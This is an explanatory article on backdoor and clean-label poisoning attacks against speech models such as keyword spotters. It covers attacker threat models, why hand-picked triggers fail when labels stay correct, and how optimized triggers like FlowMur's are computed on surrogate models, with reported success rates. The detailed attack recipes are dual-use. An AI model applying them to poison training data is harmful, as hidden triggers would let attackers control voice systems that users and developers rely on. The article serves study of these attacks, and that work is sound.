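# Optimized triggers for clean-label and low-budget poisoning of speech models

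## What is a backdoor in a speech model, and what limits the attacker?

A backdoor attack on a speech model is a kind of data poisoning in which an attacker alters some of the model's training recordings. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular sound, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers. In audio, the trigger can be a whistle, an ultrasonic pulse or a patch of noise too faint for most listeners to notice.

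The simplest attacks require the attacker to control both the sound and the labels of the training recordings. A more constrained attacker cannot change the labels, controls only a few recordings and has never seen the victim's model. Under these limits, a sound picked by hand (a designated trigger) often works poorly, but the attacker can instead compute one using a substitute model (an optimized trigger).

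### From waveform to label

When someone says "activate the lights" to a device, the microphone produces a waveform, which is a list of pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. How the device processes these readings depends on the kind of model it runs.

A keyword spotter sorts a short clip into one of a fixed list of words. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, described the dataset on which many of the attack experiments run: 105,829 clips of 35 words, none longer than a second, from 2,618 speakers. A spotter of this sort cannot process the whole command. It receives a second of it, perhaps the part with "lights", and returns "lights" if that word is on its list. (Warden's list does not include it; "on" is about as close as it gets.)

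Most of the spotters in these experiments take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as input instead of the raw waveform. MFCCs compactly describe how a sound's energy is spread across mel bands, which are frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023), the program boosts the high frequencies, cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, takes the Fourier transform of each frame, adds up the energy in each mel band, takes logarithms and compresses the result with a discrete cosine transform. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps 13 coefficients per frame and starts a new frame every 512 readings, so a one-second clip shrinks from 16,000 numbers to about 400.

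A neural network, the classifier, turns those numbers into a score for each word. To train it, the developer adjusts its weights to minimize the total loss, ∑ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is a clip, *y* is its label, *f* is the model and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The loss doesn't specify which part of the clip the model should use, and every backdoor in this field depends on that. For example, if a whistle always accompanies "lights", the whistle can predict the label as well as the word does.

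A spoken language understanding model takes a whole utterance and returns what the speaker wants done. The usual test set is Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of smart-home commands that *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) introduced. Each utterance is labelled with an action, an object and a location, so "activate the lights" becomes *activate, lights, none* because the speaker named no room. *Three-Module Modeling For End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Using Pre-trained DNN-HMM-Based Acoustic-Phonetic Model* (2022) counts 31 distinct intents and 23,132 training utterances, about 750 per intent. Developers can also define the classes differently. *End-to-End Neural Transformer Based Spoken Language Understanding* (2020) predicts the parts of the label one after the other in one set-up, and in another treats each of 248 phrases as its own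 class. The 248-class set-up leaves about 93 recordings per class, so an attacker who may alter only one class has far fewer recordings to poison.

Neither kind of model transcribes speech. Optimized clean-label attacks are less developed for systems that do. *GhostWord* (2026), a backdoor attack on transcription, uses simple noise as its trigger and lists optimization as a possible way to move from dirty-label to clean-label attacks.

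### Dirty labels, clean labels and a misnamed attack

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify "activate the lights" as *deactivate, lights, none* whenever a whistle sounds. The source class is then *activate* and the target class is *deactivate*.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes training recordings of "activate the lights", mixes in the whistle and changes their labels to *deactivate*. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) writes this as changing (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + click, *y*<sub>target</sub>). Anyone who plays one of these recordings and reads its label can tell that they don't match.

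In clean-label poisoning, the attacker takes recordings of people saying "deactivate the lights", mixes in the whistle and leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker hopes the model will learn to associate the whistle with *deactivate* strongly enough to override the words "activate the lights" in later recordings. This is difficult because the words in the poisoned recordings already predict their label.

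Clean-label poisoning comes from work on images. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) studied an attacker who has no control over labelling and whose poisoned images would look correctly labelled to an expert. The attacker aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test image, not every input with a trigger. A recording with a clean label may still have been altered, a distinction that *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) makes explicit. Most clean-label attacks change the data; the survey's exception is an attack that only reorders it.

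Papers don't use these terms consistently. Xin and colleagues write "poison-label" and Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-CLBA*, write "poisoned label"; both mean dirty-label. Mengara (2024), in *A Backdoor Approach with Inverted Labels Using Dirty Label-Flipping Attacks*, lists the DirtyFlipping attack among the paper's contributions as a "clean-label" backdoor. But in the method section, the attacker adds a clapping sound to a recording and, with a set probability, replaces its label with a chosen "dirty" one. Mengara's own introduction gives the standard definition, that clean-label attacks leave labels unaffected, so DirtyFlipping is a dirty-label attack. Mengara reports 100% success rates for all seven networks on one dataset, with 1% of the data poisoned, but these results are not evidence of what an attacker can do when labels stay correct.

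Papers in this field report two numbers. Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on recordings without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test recordings from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Papers shorten it to ASR, which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition. Recordings from the target class are excluded because a model with no backdoor would usually assign them to that class anyway, giving it a rate of about 10% on a test with ten equal classes. Lan and colleagues state this exclusion. Xin and colleagues do not, but they report a rate as low as 2.45% for one failed trigger, which suggests that they applied it too.

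Benign accuracy is averaged over all classes, so it can hide damage to a single class. A clean-label attacker alters only target-class recordings, so any harm to ordinary performance will probably fall on that class. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack on images, therefore reports a third metric, the accuracy on untriggered examples of the target class.

### How quiet is a quiet trigger?

Researchers state the loudness of a trigger as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with the speech as the signal and the trigger as the noise:

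SNR = 10 log₁₀( ‖*x*‖² / ‖*sδ*‖² )

Here *x* is the recording, *δ* is the trigger and *s* is a volume factor. Lan and colleagues set *s* separately for each recording, so that louder speech gets a louder trigger and the speech-to-trigger ratio is the same in every poisoned clip.

Each additional 10 dB divides the trigger's power by ten, and amplitude scales with the square root of power. At 20 dB the trigger has one hundredth of the speech's power and 10% of its amplitude. At 30 dB it has one thousandth of the power and about 3% of the amplitude. The clicks in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* are at around 0 dB, about as loud as the speech, so we can learn little about faint triggers from its results.

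Lan and colleagues calculate the ratio over the entire clip, but their default trigger lasts only half of it. Packing the same energy into half the time raises the trigger's amplitude while it sounds from about 3% to about 4.5%. A 30 dB trigger may also be audible. Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues (2026) estimate a median speech-to-background-noise ratio of 49.8 dB for the clips they could measure in *Neyshekar*, a corpus of Persian speech that contributors recorded on their own devices. They use a different formula, so the comparison is rough, but a 30 dB trigger would be much louder than the background noise in a room that quiet.

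### Computing a sound with gradients

During training, a program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in the network would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It can do the same for the input, with the weights held fixed, by calculating whether raising or lowering each of the 16,000 readings in a second of sound would move the model's answer for "activate the lights" towards *deactivate*, and by how much. This list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the input. The program can calculate it back through the MFCC steps to the waveform because each step is a differentiable function.

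Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient repeatedly while keeping the added sound small:

*δ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = Π<sub>*ε*</sub>( *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *α* ∇<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) )

The part inside the brackets takes a step of size *α* in the direction that lowers the loss for the target label *y*<sub>*t*</sub>. The projection Π<sub>*ε*</sub> then cuts any change larger than *ε* back to that size. For example, if the waveform runs from −1 to 1 and *ε* is 0.01, a change of 0.013 to a single reading is cut to 0.01. The procedure can tailor a change to one recording, or produce one trigger for many recordings by using a shared *δ*. Lan and colleagues use *ε* to limit the change to each reading and the SNR to limit the total energy of the change.

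All this requires a model whose weights the attacker can read. An attacker who lacks the victim's model trains a substitute, called a surrogate model (or proxy model in some papers), and computes the attack on it. The attack must then transfer, meaning it must also work on the victim's model.

### Five separate limits

The US standards body NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine learning by what they control and, separately, by what they know. The capabilities it lists include control over training data and a "label limit", which distinguishes clean-label poisoning. A backdoor also requires some control over the input at test time, because someone or something has to produce the trigger. Beyond that, speech papers differ on five points, and an attacker who is weak on one may be strong on another.

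| | Xin and colleagues | Lan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Attacker changes them, except in one experiment | Attacker keeps them | Attacker keeps them |
| Number of recordings | 5% of the training set in the main comparison | 70% of the target class by default | "A significant volume" |
| Access to other classes | Needed when labels change | None in the victim's dataset | Needs source-class recordings |
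| Knowledge of the model | None | The general task only | Its internal features |
| Influence on training | None | None | Some |

Crowdsourcing, the setting that Xin and colleagues assume, shows where the first two limits come from. A developer invites the public to record speech, and a malicious participant uploads poisoned clips but does not alter anyone else's. In the collection that Warden ran, a website displayed a word, recorded the participant saying it, and used the displayed word as the label. One complete session produced 135 clips, including five of each core word, so an honest participant contributed five recordings of "stop" to a set that ended up with 3,872. A paid worker later typed the word heard in each clip, and Warden removed any clip where the answer differed from the label. This check has a good chance of removing a clip of "go" labeled "stop", but it would probably miss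 a faint noise added to a clip of "stop".

In other collections, one contributor can supply thousands of clips. The median contributor to Neyshekar supplied 129, but the largest supplied 5,935 of 62,279, nearly a tenth. In the Persian part of Common Voice, Mozilla's crowdsourced speech collection, Amirivojdan and colleagues found a median of 8 clips per contributor and a maximum of 20,949. "A few recordings" can therefore mean five or several thousand, depending on which contributor is the attacker. The Neyshekar reviewer also rejected clips with disruptive background noise, which should exclude a loud whistle. In a reliability test, however, four annotators agreed on rejections only 72.3% of the time.

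A contributor's trigger would also have to survive compression and trimming, since Warden's site received compressed audio and then trimmed each clip to its loudest second. Most experiments don't test this because researchers usually add the trigger to the finished files.

Access to other classes matters because an optimized trigger has to pull other words towards the target, and the attacker needs recordings of other words to compute it. Lan and colleagues give their attacker only the target class from the victim's dataset, plus an auxiliary set of different words. They call this the strictest restriction on knowledge in the literature, but it does not strictly limit how many recordings the attacker can alter. Seventy per cent of the "stop" recordings would be about 2,700 clips, as many as some 540 of Warden's participants would honestly contribute. Somebody who republishes a whole dataset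 could alter that many, and Lan and colleagues do say that the adversary releases the poisoned dataset, but such a person would also have the other classes and the labels.

NIST calls attackers white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know almost nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. An attacker who knows which features the victim extracts from the data is already gray-box. Much of this work is gray-box in that sense. In the main experiments of Lan and colleagues, for example, the surrogate has a different architecture from the victim's model, but both take MFCCs as input. Huang and colleagues object that PGD attacks need gradients an outsider cannot get. But their own method, as they formulate it, uses feature vectors from inside the target network at every step, which an outsider would not normally have either.

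An easily overlooked limit is whether the attacker can influence training. In the attack by Lan and colleagues, the victim trains on the poisoned data without the attacker's involvement. Huang and colleagues let the attacker influence training, and in an earlier attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacker optimized the trigger and the victim's model together. An attacker with that much control has little need to keep the labels correct.

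## Why do ordinary triggers fail when labels stay correct?

A model learns a trigger only as far as the trigger helps it predict the training labels. If those labels are correct, the trigger adds little predictive information.

### Competition between the word and the trigger

Training corrects errors. With cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use, a recording changes the model roughly in proportion to the probability the model still gives to wrong labels. A half-trained model might give the right label a probability of 95% when someone says "activate the lights" or "deactivate the lights", but not respond to whistles yet.

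When a recording of "activate the lights" contains the whistle and has the dirty label *deactivate*, the model gives that label a probability of 5%, so the error is 95%. Changing the model's response to the words won't remove this error, because hundreds of untouched recordings of the same words have the label *activate*. The whistle distinguishes this recording from the others, so most of the correction changes the model's response to the whistle.

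When the whistle accompanies "deactivate the lights" under its correct label, the model already gives that label a probability of 95%, which leaves an error of 5%. The correction is one nineteenth as large as it would be for a 95% error, and the whistle gets only part of it because the words also predict that label.

This argument comes from research on images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) argues that a model has little need to associate a trigger with a label it can already predict from the image. An earlier draft of that paper, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, adds a second difficulty. At test time the attacker plays the whistle over "activate the lights", and the whistle has to outweigh the evidence for *activate* in those words. Dirty-label training includes examples of this conflict in which the label matches the whistle instead of the words. Clean-label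 training never includes them, so even a model that has learned to associate the whistle with the target label may not have learned the association strongly enough to override the words.

### A classifier with two features

A classifier with only two inputs makes the difference easy to calculate. Let *w* be +1 if the speaker says "deactivate" and −1 if the speaker says "activate". Let *t* be 1 if a whistle sounds and 0 if not. The classifier computes

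score = *a*·*w* + *b*·*t*

and answers *deactivate* if the score is positive. Suppose that training picks the smallest weights (the smallest *a*² + *b*²) that give every *deactivate* clip a score of at least 1 and every *activate* clip a score of at most −1. Support vector machines use this rule, and on data this simple, ordinary gradient training drifts towards the same proportions.

The unpoisoned clips have no whistle, so they only require *a* to be at least 1. The poisoned clips determine *b*:

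| Poisoning | Poisoned clip | What it requires | Weights learned | Score of "activate" plus whistle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | *w* = −1, *t* = 1, label *deactivate* | −*a* + *b* ≥ 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | −1 + 2 = +1, attack succeeds |
| Clean-label | *w* = +1, *t* = 1, label *deactivate* | *a* + *b* ≥ 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | −1 + 0 = −1, attack fails |

In the clean-label case, *a* = 1 already satisfies the requirement, so the whistle gets no weight. With gradient training, if both weights start at zero, the whistle gains some weight early on, before the classifier has learned the word. But the whistle's weight *b* can't exceed the word's weight *a* times the overall poisoning rate. With 5% of the clips poisoned, *b* is at most a twentieth of *a*, and the attack needs *b* to be larger than *a*.

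One remedy is to make the word less informative in the poisoned clips. Suppose the attacker distorts these clips so that *w* falls from +1 to *r*, although a person still hears "deactivate". The requirement becomes *r* + *b* ≥ 1, so *b* = 1 − *r*, and "activate" with a whistle scores −1 + (1 − *r*) = −*r*. If the distortion halves the word's evidence (*r* = 0.5), the whistle gets a weight of 0.5 and the attack still fails. If it erases the evidence (*r* = 0), the result is a tie. The attack works only if *r* is negative, so the poisoned clip must contain some evidence for "activate". At *r* = −1, the numbers are the same as in dirty-label poisoning.

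The attacker needs less distortion if they play the whistle louder at test time. At three times the amplitude, with *r* = 0.5, the score is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5. If the attacker has not distorted the clips at all, the whistle's weight is zero, so playing it louder doesn't change the score.

The other remedy is to make the trigger more informative. A whistle has nothing to do with the word "deactivate". Suppose the attacker instead computes a sound that raises *w* by 1.2. Then "activate" with this sound scores −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, even though *b* is still zero. This attacker would not need to poison anything, but only because they know exactly which feature the classifier uses. An attacker who has only a surrogate model can approximate that feature, then poison some recordings so that the victim's model learns to treat the sound as a sign of the target class.

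### The two remedies in image research

Turner and colleagues first tested an ordinary trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner of the image. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class. When they changed the labels, about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for the attack to work. When they kept the labels correct, they poisoned 1,250 images, which is 25% of the target class and 2.5% of the training set, yet the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

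They then made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. Their better method uses projected gradient descent to change each image so that the loss for its correct label rises. They kept the changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label, and computed them on a separate model they had trained beforehand. With 75 images poisoned this way (1.5% of the target class, 0.15% overall), the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. The plain trigger had no real effect with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

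Their other method used a generative adversarial network, an image-generating model, to blend each image towards a different class. It was weaker, and the toy classifier suggests why. Turner and colleagues say the blended images are blurry and lack clear features, which corresponds to *r* near zero. A model can classify such images with a modest weight on the trigger, but that weight is too small to override the features of a sharp image from another class. The gradient method adds features of a wrong class, which makes *r* negative. Consistent with this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, while adding a lot made it ineffective.

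During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and remained high without it, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. This is the most direct evidence for the argument because it shows what the model used, not only how often the attack worked.

Amplifying the trigger at test time also helped. Turner and colleagues trained models on a faint version of the pattern and tested them with the full-strength one. Wherever the faint pattern had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern nearly always succeeded.

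*Narcissus* instead computed a trigger that resembles the target class, as FlowMur later did for speech. It also contains the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of poisoning, because it tests the same triggers at the same rate with and without label changes. With 25 CIFAR-10 images poisoned (0.05% of the training set, 0.5% of the target class), a corner patch succeeded 88.12% of the time with changed labels and 2.60% with correct ones. For a pattern blended into the whole image, the figures were 77.99% and 1.40%.

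Under the same conditions, the computed trigger reached 97.36%. A version whose surrogate model never saw the target class reached 85.88%, which the paper compares with a maximum of 3.21% for earlier clean-label attacks. That maximum, from the method of Turner and colleagues, covers only attacks that aim to redirect every other class. Two attacks that redirect a single source class reached 4.87% and 6.00%.

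The gap is large, but the test conditions favour the newer attack. Turner and colleagues needed 75 images to pass 50% on half of their classes, so 25 images is below the range where their method works. *Narcissus* also tested only one CIFAR-10 target class, "bird", and Turner and colleagues had found that results vary considerably between classes. However, the older attack had access to training images from every class, while the newer one used only the target class and unrelated images.

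Changing the labels does not guarantee success either. With 50 poisoned images in a set of 100,000, the corner patch succeeded only 0.39% of the time, even though those images were mislabelled. The toy classifier would learn the trigger from a single mislabelled clip because it has no other way to fit that clip. A large network may memorize a few odd examples instead of learning the trigger.

### Rain, pitch and timbre in keyword spotters

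Xin and colleagues chose rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers because listeners would not find these sounds strange. They added free recordings of them to the speech, sample by sample. They trained two networks on 22,384 clips of ten words from Speech Commands. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns in the features, and the other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the frames in sequence.

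With changed labels and 5% of the training set poisoned, all three sounds had attack success rates above 99% on the CNN and between 96.13% and 99.97% on the LSTM. In another test with rain, poisoning 2% of the training set was enough to raise the success rate above 90% on both networks.

Xin and colleagues then kept the labels correct. The CNN passed 90% at an overall poisoning rate of 5%, which they give as 1,000 clips, and the LSTM needed more. A clean-label attacker has to take all of these clips from one class, so with ten classes of similar size, 1,000 clips are about half of the recordings of the target word. The overall rate can't go much above 10%, because at that point the attacker has poisoned the entire class.

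The rain trigger lasted as long as the word, and the method adds it without reducing its volume, so it was not faint. The paper gives no signal-to-noise ratio, so we can't tell from its result how well a quiet sound would work.

In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered the voice instead of adding background noise. Their pitch attack raises the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones and inserts a short high-pitched signal next to the loudest part, where listeners are less likely to notice it. Their timbre attack uses voice-conversion software to make the clip sound as if a specific other person had spoken it. They chose both triggers by hand. The target word was "left". They tested four networks, including an LSTM and a transformer, and averaged three runs of each.

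Cai and colleagues also tested clean-label versions of both attacks. They cite earlier work to explain that features of the target class make the trigger harder to learn, the same competition Turner and colleagues described. The table shows their results beside those for rain. The clip counts and class shares are estimates based on dataset sizes.

| Trigger | Labels | Overall poisoning rate | Poisoned clips | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
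|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (Xin and colleagues) | Changed | 2% | 400 | – | Over 90% on both networks |
| Rain | Kept | 5% | 1,000 | About 50% | Over 90% on the CNN |
| Pitch (Cai and colleagues) | Changed | 1% | 240 | – | 93% on average (90–96%) |
| Pitch | Kept | 9% | 2,100 | About 90% | 81% on average |
| Timbre (Cai and colleagues) | Changed | 1% | 240 | – | 97% on average (92–100%) |
| Timbre | Kept | 9% | 2,100 | About 90% | 73% on average |

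Even with nine times as many poisoned clips, the clean-label pitch attack did 12 percentage points worse than the dirty-label one, and the timbre attack did 24 points worse. Cai and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole dataset, so a 9% rate probably means they altered nearly every recording of "left", the target class. If they meant 9% of the target class in this one experiment, they altered only about 210 clips, and the attack is far more efficient than it looks here.

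The timbre trigger worked better than the pitch trigger when labels were changed, but worse when they stayed correct. The paper doesn't explain why, but feature competition is a plausible reason. Thousands of people recorded Speech Commands, and each word occurs in many voices, so a keyword spotter learns to ignore who is speaking. Changed labels force it to use one particular voice as a cue, whereas it can fit correct labels while still ignoring that voice. The pitch attack also inserts a signal that ordinary speech lacks, and the model may learn that signal more easily.

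A test that raised the pitch without inserting the signal supports the same conclusion. Even with changed labels, a shift of one semitone succeeded 5% to 38% of the time, depending on the network, while a shift of seven semitones succeeded 82% to 89% of the time. People's voices differ by far more than a semitone, so such a small shift is a weak predictor of the label.

The toy classifier predicts that an ordinary trigger will never work with correct labels, but the rain trigger passed 90%. This is probably because some speakers mumble and some clips cut off part of the word. In those clips *r* is already low, so the trigger improves the prediction. An attacker who poisons half of a class at random will include many of these clips, while one who poisons a handful may include none.

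Poisoning most of a class can also lower the model's accuracy on untriggered examples of that class. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of the target class, the model relied on it completely and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. *Narcissus* found that hand-picked triggers and the method of Turner and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time once 70% of the target class was poisoned. However, accuracy on untriggered images of that class fell from 94% to around 85%. No other class was below 89%, so a developer who compared accuracy across classes could notice the drop.

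## How is a trigger optimized on a surrogate model?

The attacker wants the sound that works best on the poisoned model. But the poisoned model doesn't exist until the victim has trained on recordings that contain the sound. In symbols, training produces weights *θ* that depend on the trigger *δ*:

*θ*(*δ*) = arg min<sub>*θ*</sub> ∑ *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), *y*), summed over the dataset poisoned with *δ*

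(Arg min means the value that makes the sum smallest.) The attacker is looking for

best *δ* = arg min<sub>*δ*</sub> ∑ *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*(*δ*)</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*<sub>*t*</sub>), summed over recordings of all classes

Any change to *δ* changes the poisoned recordings and therefore every weight in the trained network. To compare two candidate triggers exactly, the attacker would have to train a model with each, so a search with 1,000 steps would need at least 1,000 training runs. Lan and colleagues call the problem intractable. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem in *COMBAT*, a 2024 attack on image classifiers.

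### Three ways around the circle

Shi and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker controls the training. According to Lan and colleagues, the attacker optimizes the trigger and the victim's model together. The attacker also places the trigger at a random point in each recording, so the model learns to respond wherever the sound occurs. The attack requires access to the victim's model and the whole training set, and it does not keep labels correct. Shi and colleagues call their triggers "unnoticeable" in their title, but Lan and colleagues class them as audible and point out that nobody tested them on listeners.

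Several of the same researchers later worked on making the trigger quieter. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, optimized a trigger to withstand changes in the words and their timing. They report attack success rates above 98.2% for digital files and 81.0% over the air. Their trigger was at least 3.54 dB below the background noise, so it had less than half the power of that noise. This figure is relative to the noise rather than the speech, so it isn't comparable with the 30 dB in FlowMur, the attack by Lan and colleagues.

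An attacker who can't touch the victim's training can compute the trigger on a fixed substitute. *Narcissus* takes this route for images. Its derivation starts from a hypothetical "oracle", the victim's own model, and asks which small pattern would make that model even more confident about images that already belong to the target class. It then puts a surrogate model in the oracle's place:

*δ* = arg min<sub>*δ*</sub> ∑ *L*(*f*<sub>sur</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*<sub>*t*</sub>), summed over target-class images only

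The attacker first trains the surrogate on public images of unrelated classes, then for five more passes on images of the target class. The attacker then starts with a blank trigger and updates it 1,000 times by projected gradient descent, limiting pixel changes to 16/255 of the full range. At test time, the attacker triples the trigger's strength.

One reason to use only target-class images is that the attacker may not know what the other classes are. Another is that a pattern moving images from "probably a bird" to "certainly a bird" should point towards the middle of the "bird" class. *Narcissus* argues that this direction depends less on the model's boundaries with other classes, so the pattern should still work on a model with different boundaries.

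The attack success rate is sensitive to the number of extra passes on the target class. With 1,000 updates, it was 85.88% without extra passes, 97.36% after five and 83.80% after fifteen. *Narcissus* attributes the drop to the passes and the trigger both lowering the same loss. If the surrogate already classifies target-class images correctly with near certainty, little loss remains for the trigger to reduce, and the gradient is small. But the data are noisy. With 150 updates, the rate was 90.60% after one pass, 77.17% after five and 90.51% after fifteen. The headline result of 97.36% is the highest of the 20 combinations of updates and passes tested; the lowest is 70.63%. An attacker who couldn't test on the victim's model would have to guess the right combination.

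Huynh and colleagues poison the surrogate while optimizing the trigger. They train a generator, a network that produces a faint noise pattern for each image, and alternate between two steps. In one step, they train the surrogate as the victim would, on ordinary images and target-class images that carry the generator's current patterns. In the other, they keep the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator so that its patterns push images towards the target class. The generator therefore learns which patterns work on a model trained on poisoned data. They report that alternating between the steps works better than not alternating when the trigger is small.

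| | Shi and colleagues | *Narcissus* | Lan and colleagues | Huynh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Speech | Images | Speech | Images |
| Model used to compute the trigger | The victim's, during training | Surrogate trained on unpoisoned data | Surrogate trained on unpoisoned data | Surrogate trained on poisoned data |
| Data the attacker needs | Whole training set | Target class and unrelated images | Target class and other words | Whole training set |
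| Trigger | One for all recordings | One for all images | One for all recordings | A different one for each image |

The generator would be hard to use against live speech. It needs the input before it can compute the trigger, and an attacker in the room can't record a sentence before the speaker finishes it. Lan and colleagues make this objection to every audio attack that tailors its trigger to the recording. FlowMur uses the same trigger for every input, so the attacker can play it at any time.

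### How FlowMur computes its trigger

Suppose the target word is "stop". The attacker has the victim's recordings of "stop", *D*<sub>*t*</sub>, but not the rest of the victim's dataset. They collect recordings of other words as an auxiliary dataset, *D*<sub>aux</sub>. For a system that recognizes English speech, Lan and colleagues suggest common phrases such as "how are you" and "thank you". The attacker combines the two sets into a surrogate dataset, *D*<sub>sur</sub>, and trains an ordinary classifier on it with correct labels. This surrogate model learns to tell "stop" from the auxiliary words, rather than from the other words in the victim's dataset, as the victim's model will have to do.

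With the surrogate's weights fixed, the attacker solves

*δ* = arg min<sub>*δ*</sub> ∑<sub>(*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*<sub>sur</sub></sub> ∑<sub>*τ* = 0 … *n*−*l*</sub> *L*( *f*<sub>sur</sub>( Add(*x*, *δ*, *τ*) + *w* ), *y*<sub>*t*</sub> ), with every reading of *δ* between −*ε* and *ε*

The loss doesn't use a recording's own label *y*, because the attacker wants the answer "stop" whatever the speaker said. The first sum covers the entire surrogate dataset, unlike in *Narcissus*, which uses only target-class examples. The surrogate already classifies most "stop" recordings correctly, so they contribute little loss, and the auxiliary words shape most of the trigger. The attacker hopes that a sound that makes the model classify 25 known words as "stop" will do the same for unknown words.

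Add(*x*, *δ*, *τ*) mixes the trigger into the recording, starting at reading *τ*. A one-second clip has *n* = 16,000 readings and the default trigger has *l* = 8,000, so the trigger can start at any of 8,001 points and still fit. The attacker sums over all of them to find a sound that works at any moment in the word. This matters more in speech than it would for an uploaded image, because an attacker who plays a trigger in a room can't time it to a speaker's first syllable.

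The last term, *w*, is background noise. For attacks over the air, Lan and colleagues draw it at random from 100 recordings of everyday sounds, so that the trigger doesn't depend on details that noise would drown out.

The double sum is too large to compute, since some 65,000 recordings with 8,001 positions each make about 500 million combinations, even before noise is added. The program therefore samples from them. It starts with random noise as the trigger and takes one recording at a time from the surrogate dataset. It mixes in the trigger at a random starting point, clips the result to the range from −1 to 1 to keep it valid audio, and then updates the trigger with one step of projected gradient descent towards the answer "stop".

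Lan and colleagues optimize the trigger over 1,000 passes through the surrogate dataset, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The optimizer therefore tries the trigger at up to 1,000 positions in each recording. A change to the trigger that helps at one position but hurts at most others cancels out over many updates.

The attacker then poisons a share of the real "stop" recordings, again choosing a random position in each. Before mixing, they multiply the trigger by the volume factor that gives the chosen SNR:

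*s* = 10<sup>−SNR/20</sup> · ‖*x*‖ / ‖*δ*‖

At 30 dB the first factor is 0.032. Take a recording with an average (root mean square) amplitude of 0.05 and a trigger half as long with an average amplitude of 0.01. The formula gives *s* = 0.22, so the trigger's amplitude falls to 0.0022. In a recording twice as loud, it would be 0.0045. A trigger added at the same volume to every recording would be obvious in the quiet ones and fainter than necessary in the loud ones.

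Because of this rescaling, *ε* limits the trigger only while the program searches for it, and *s* sets the final volume. Lan and colleagues don't give the value of *ε*, so a reader can't tell how much the trigger's volume differs between the search and the attack.

For attacks over the air, the attacker also adds background noise to every target-class recording, which should help the victim's model recognize the trigger and the word in noisy places. But if all the "stop" recordings contain added noise and the other words don't, the model might learn to predict "stop" from the noise itself. Lan and colleagues don't examine this possibility. Testing the model on other words with noise but no trigger, and counting how many it took for "stop", would show whether this had happened.

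### What the experiments found

Lan and colleagues split Speech Commands at random into 10 words for the victim and 25 for the attacker's auxiliary set. They also randomly split a set of Persian football terms, such as "red card" and "free kick", into 8 for the victim and 10 for the attacker. The surrogate was a small convolutional network, and the victim's model was a larger one. By default they poisoned 70% of the target class at 30 dB, with a trigger half as long as the clip. For Speech Commands, 70% of the target class is about 1,600 clips, or 7% of the training set.

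They compared the result with a whistle, following Xin and colleagues. One version put the whistle at a fixed position in every poisoned clip, and another put it at random positions. They also attacked a speaker recognizer, which identifies the person talking. They used ten people from VCTK, a corpus of English speakers, as the victim's classes and twenty others as auxiliary data.

| Trigger | Speech Commands | Persian football terms | Speaker recognition |
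|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle, fixed position | 36.17% | 25.76% | 14.43% |
| Whistle, random position | 56.65% | 56.33% | 59.49% |
| Optimized, random position | 99.83% | 98.29% | 98.20% |

Benign accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of the unpoisoned models in all nine cases. The choice of target had little effect on the success rate. When Lan and colleagues made each of the ten English words the target in turn, only one of the 90 pairs of spoken word and target had a success rate below 95%, at 93.75%. One of the 56 Persian pairs was below 90%.

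The gap between the two whistles shows how much position matters, but it may come more from the test than from the whistle. If the test clips also had the whistle at random positions, a model trained on a fixed position would be at a disadvantage. Lan and colleagues don't state where they placed the whistle in the test clips, but they report that the gap closes as the whistle approaches the length of the clip and has hardly any room to move, which fits random placement.

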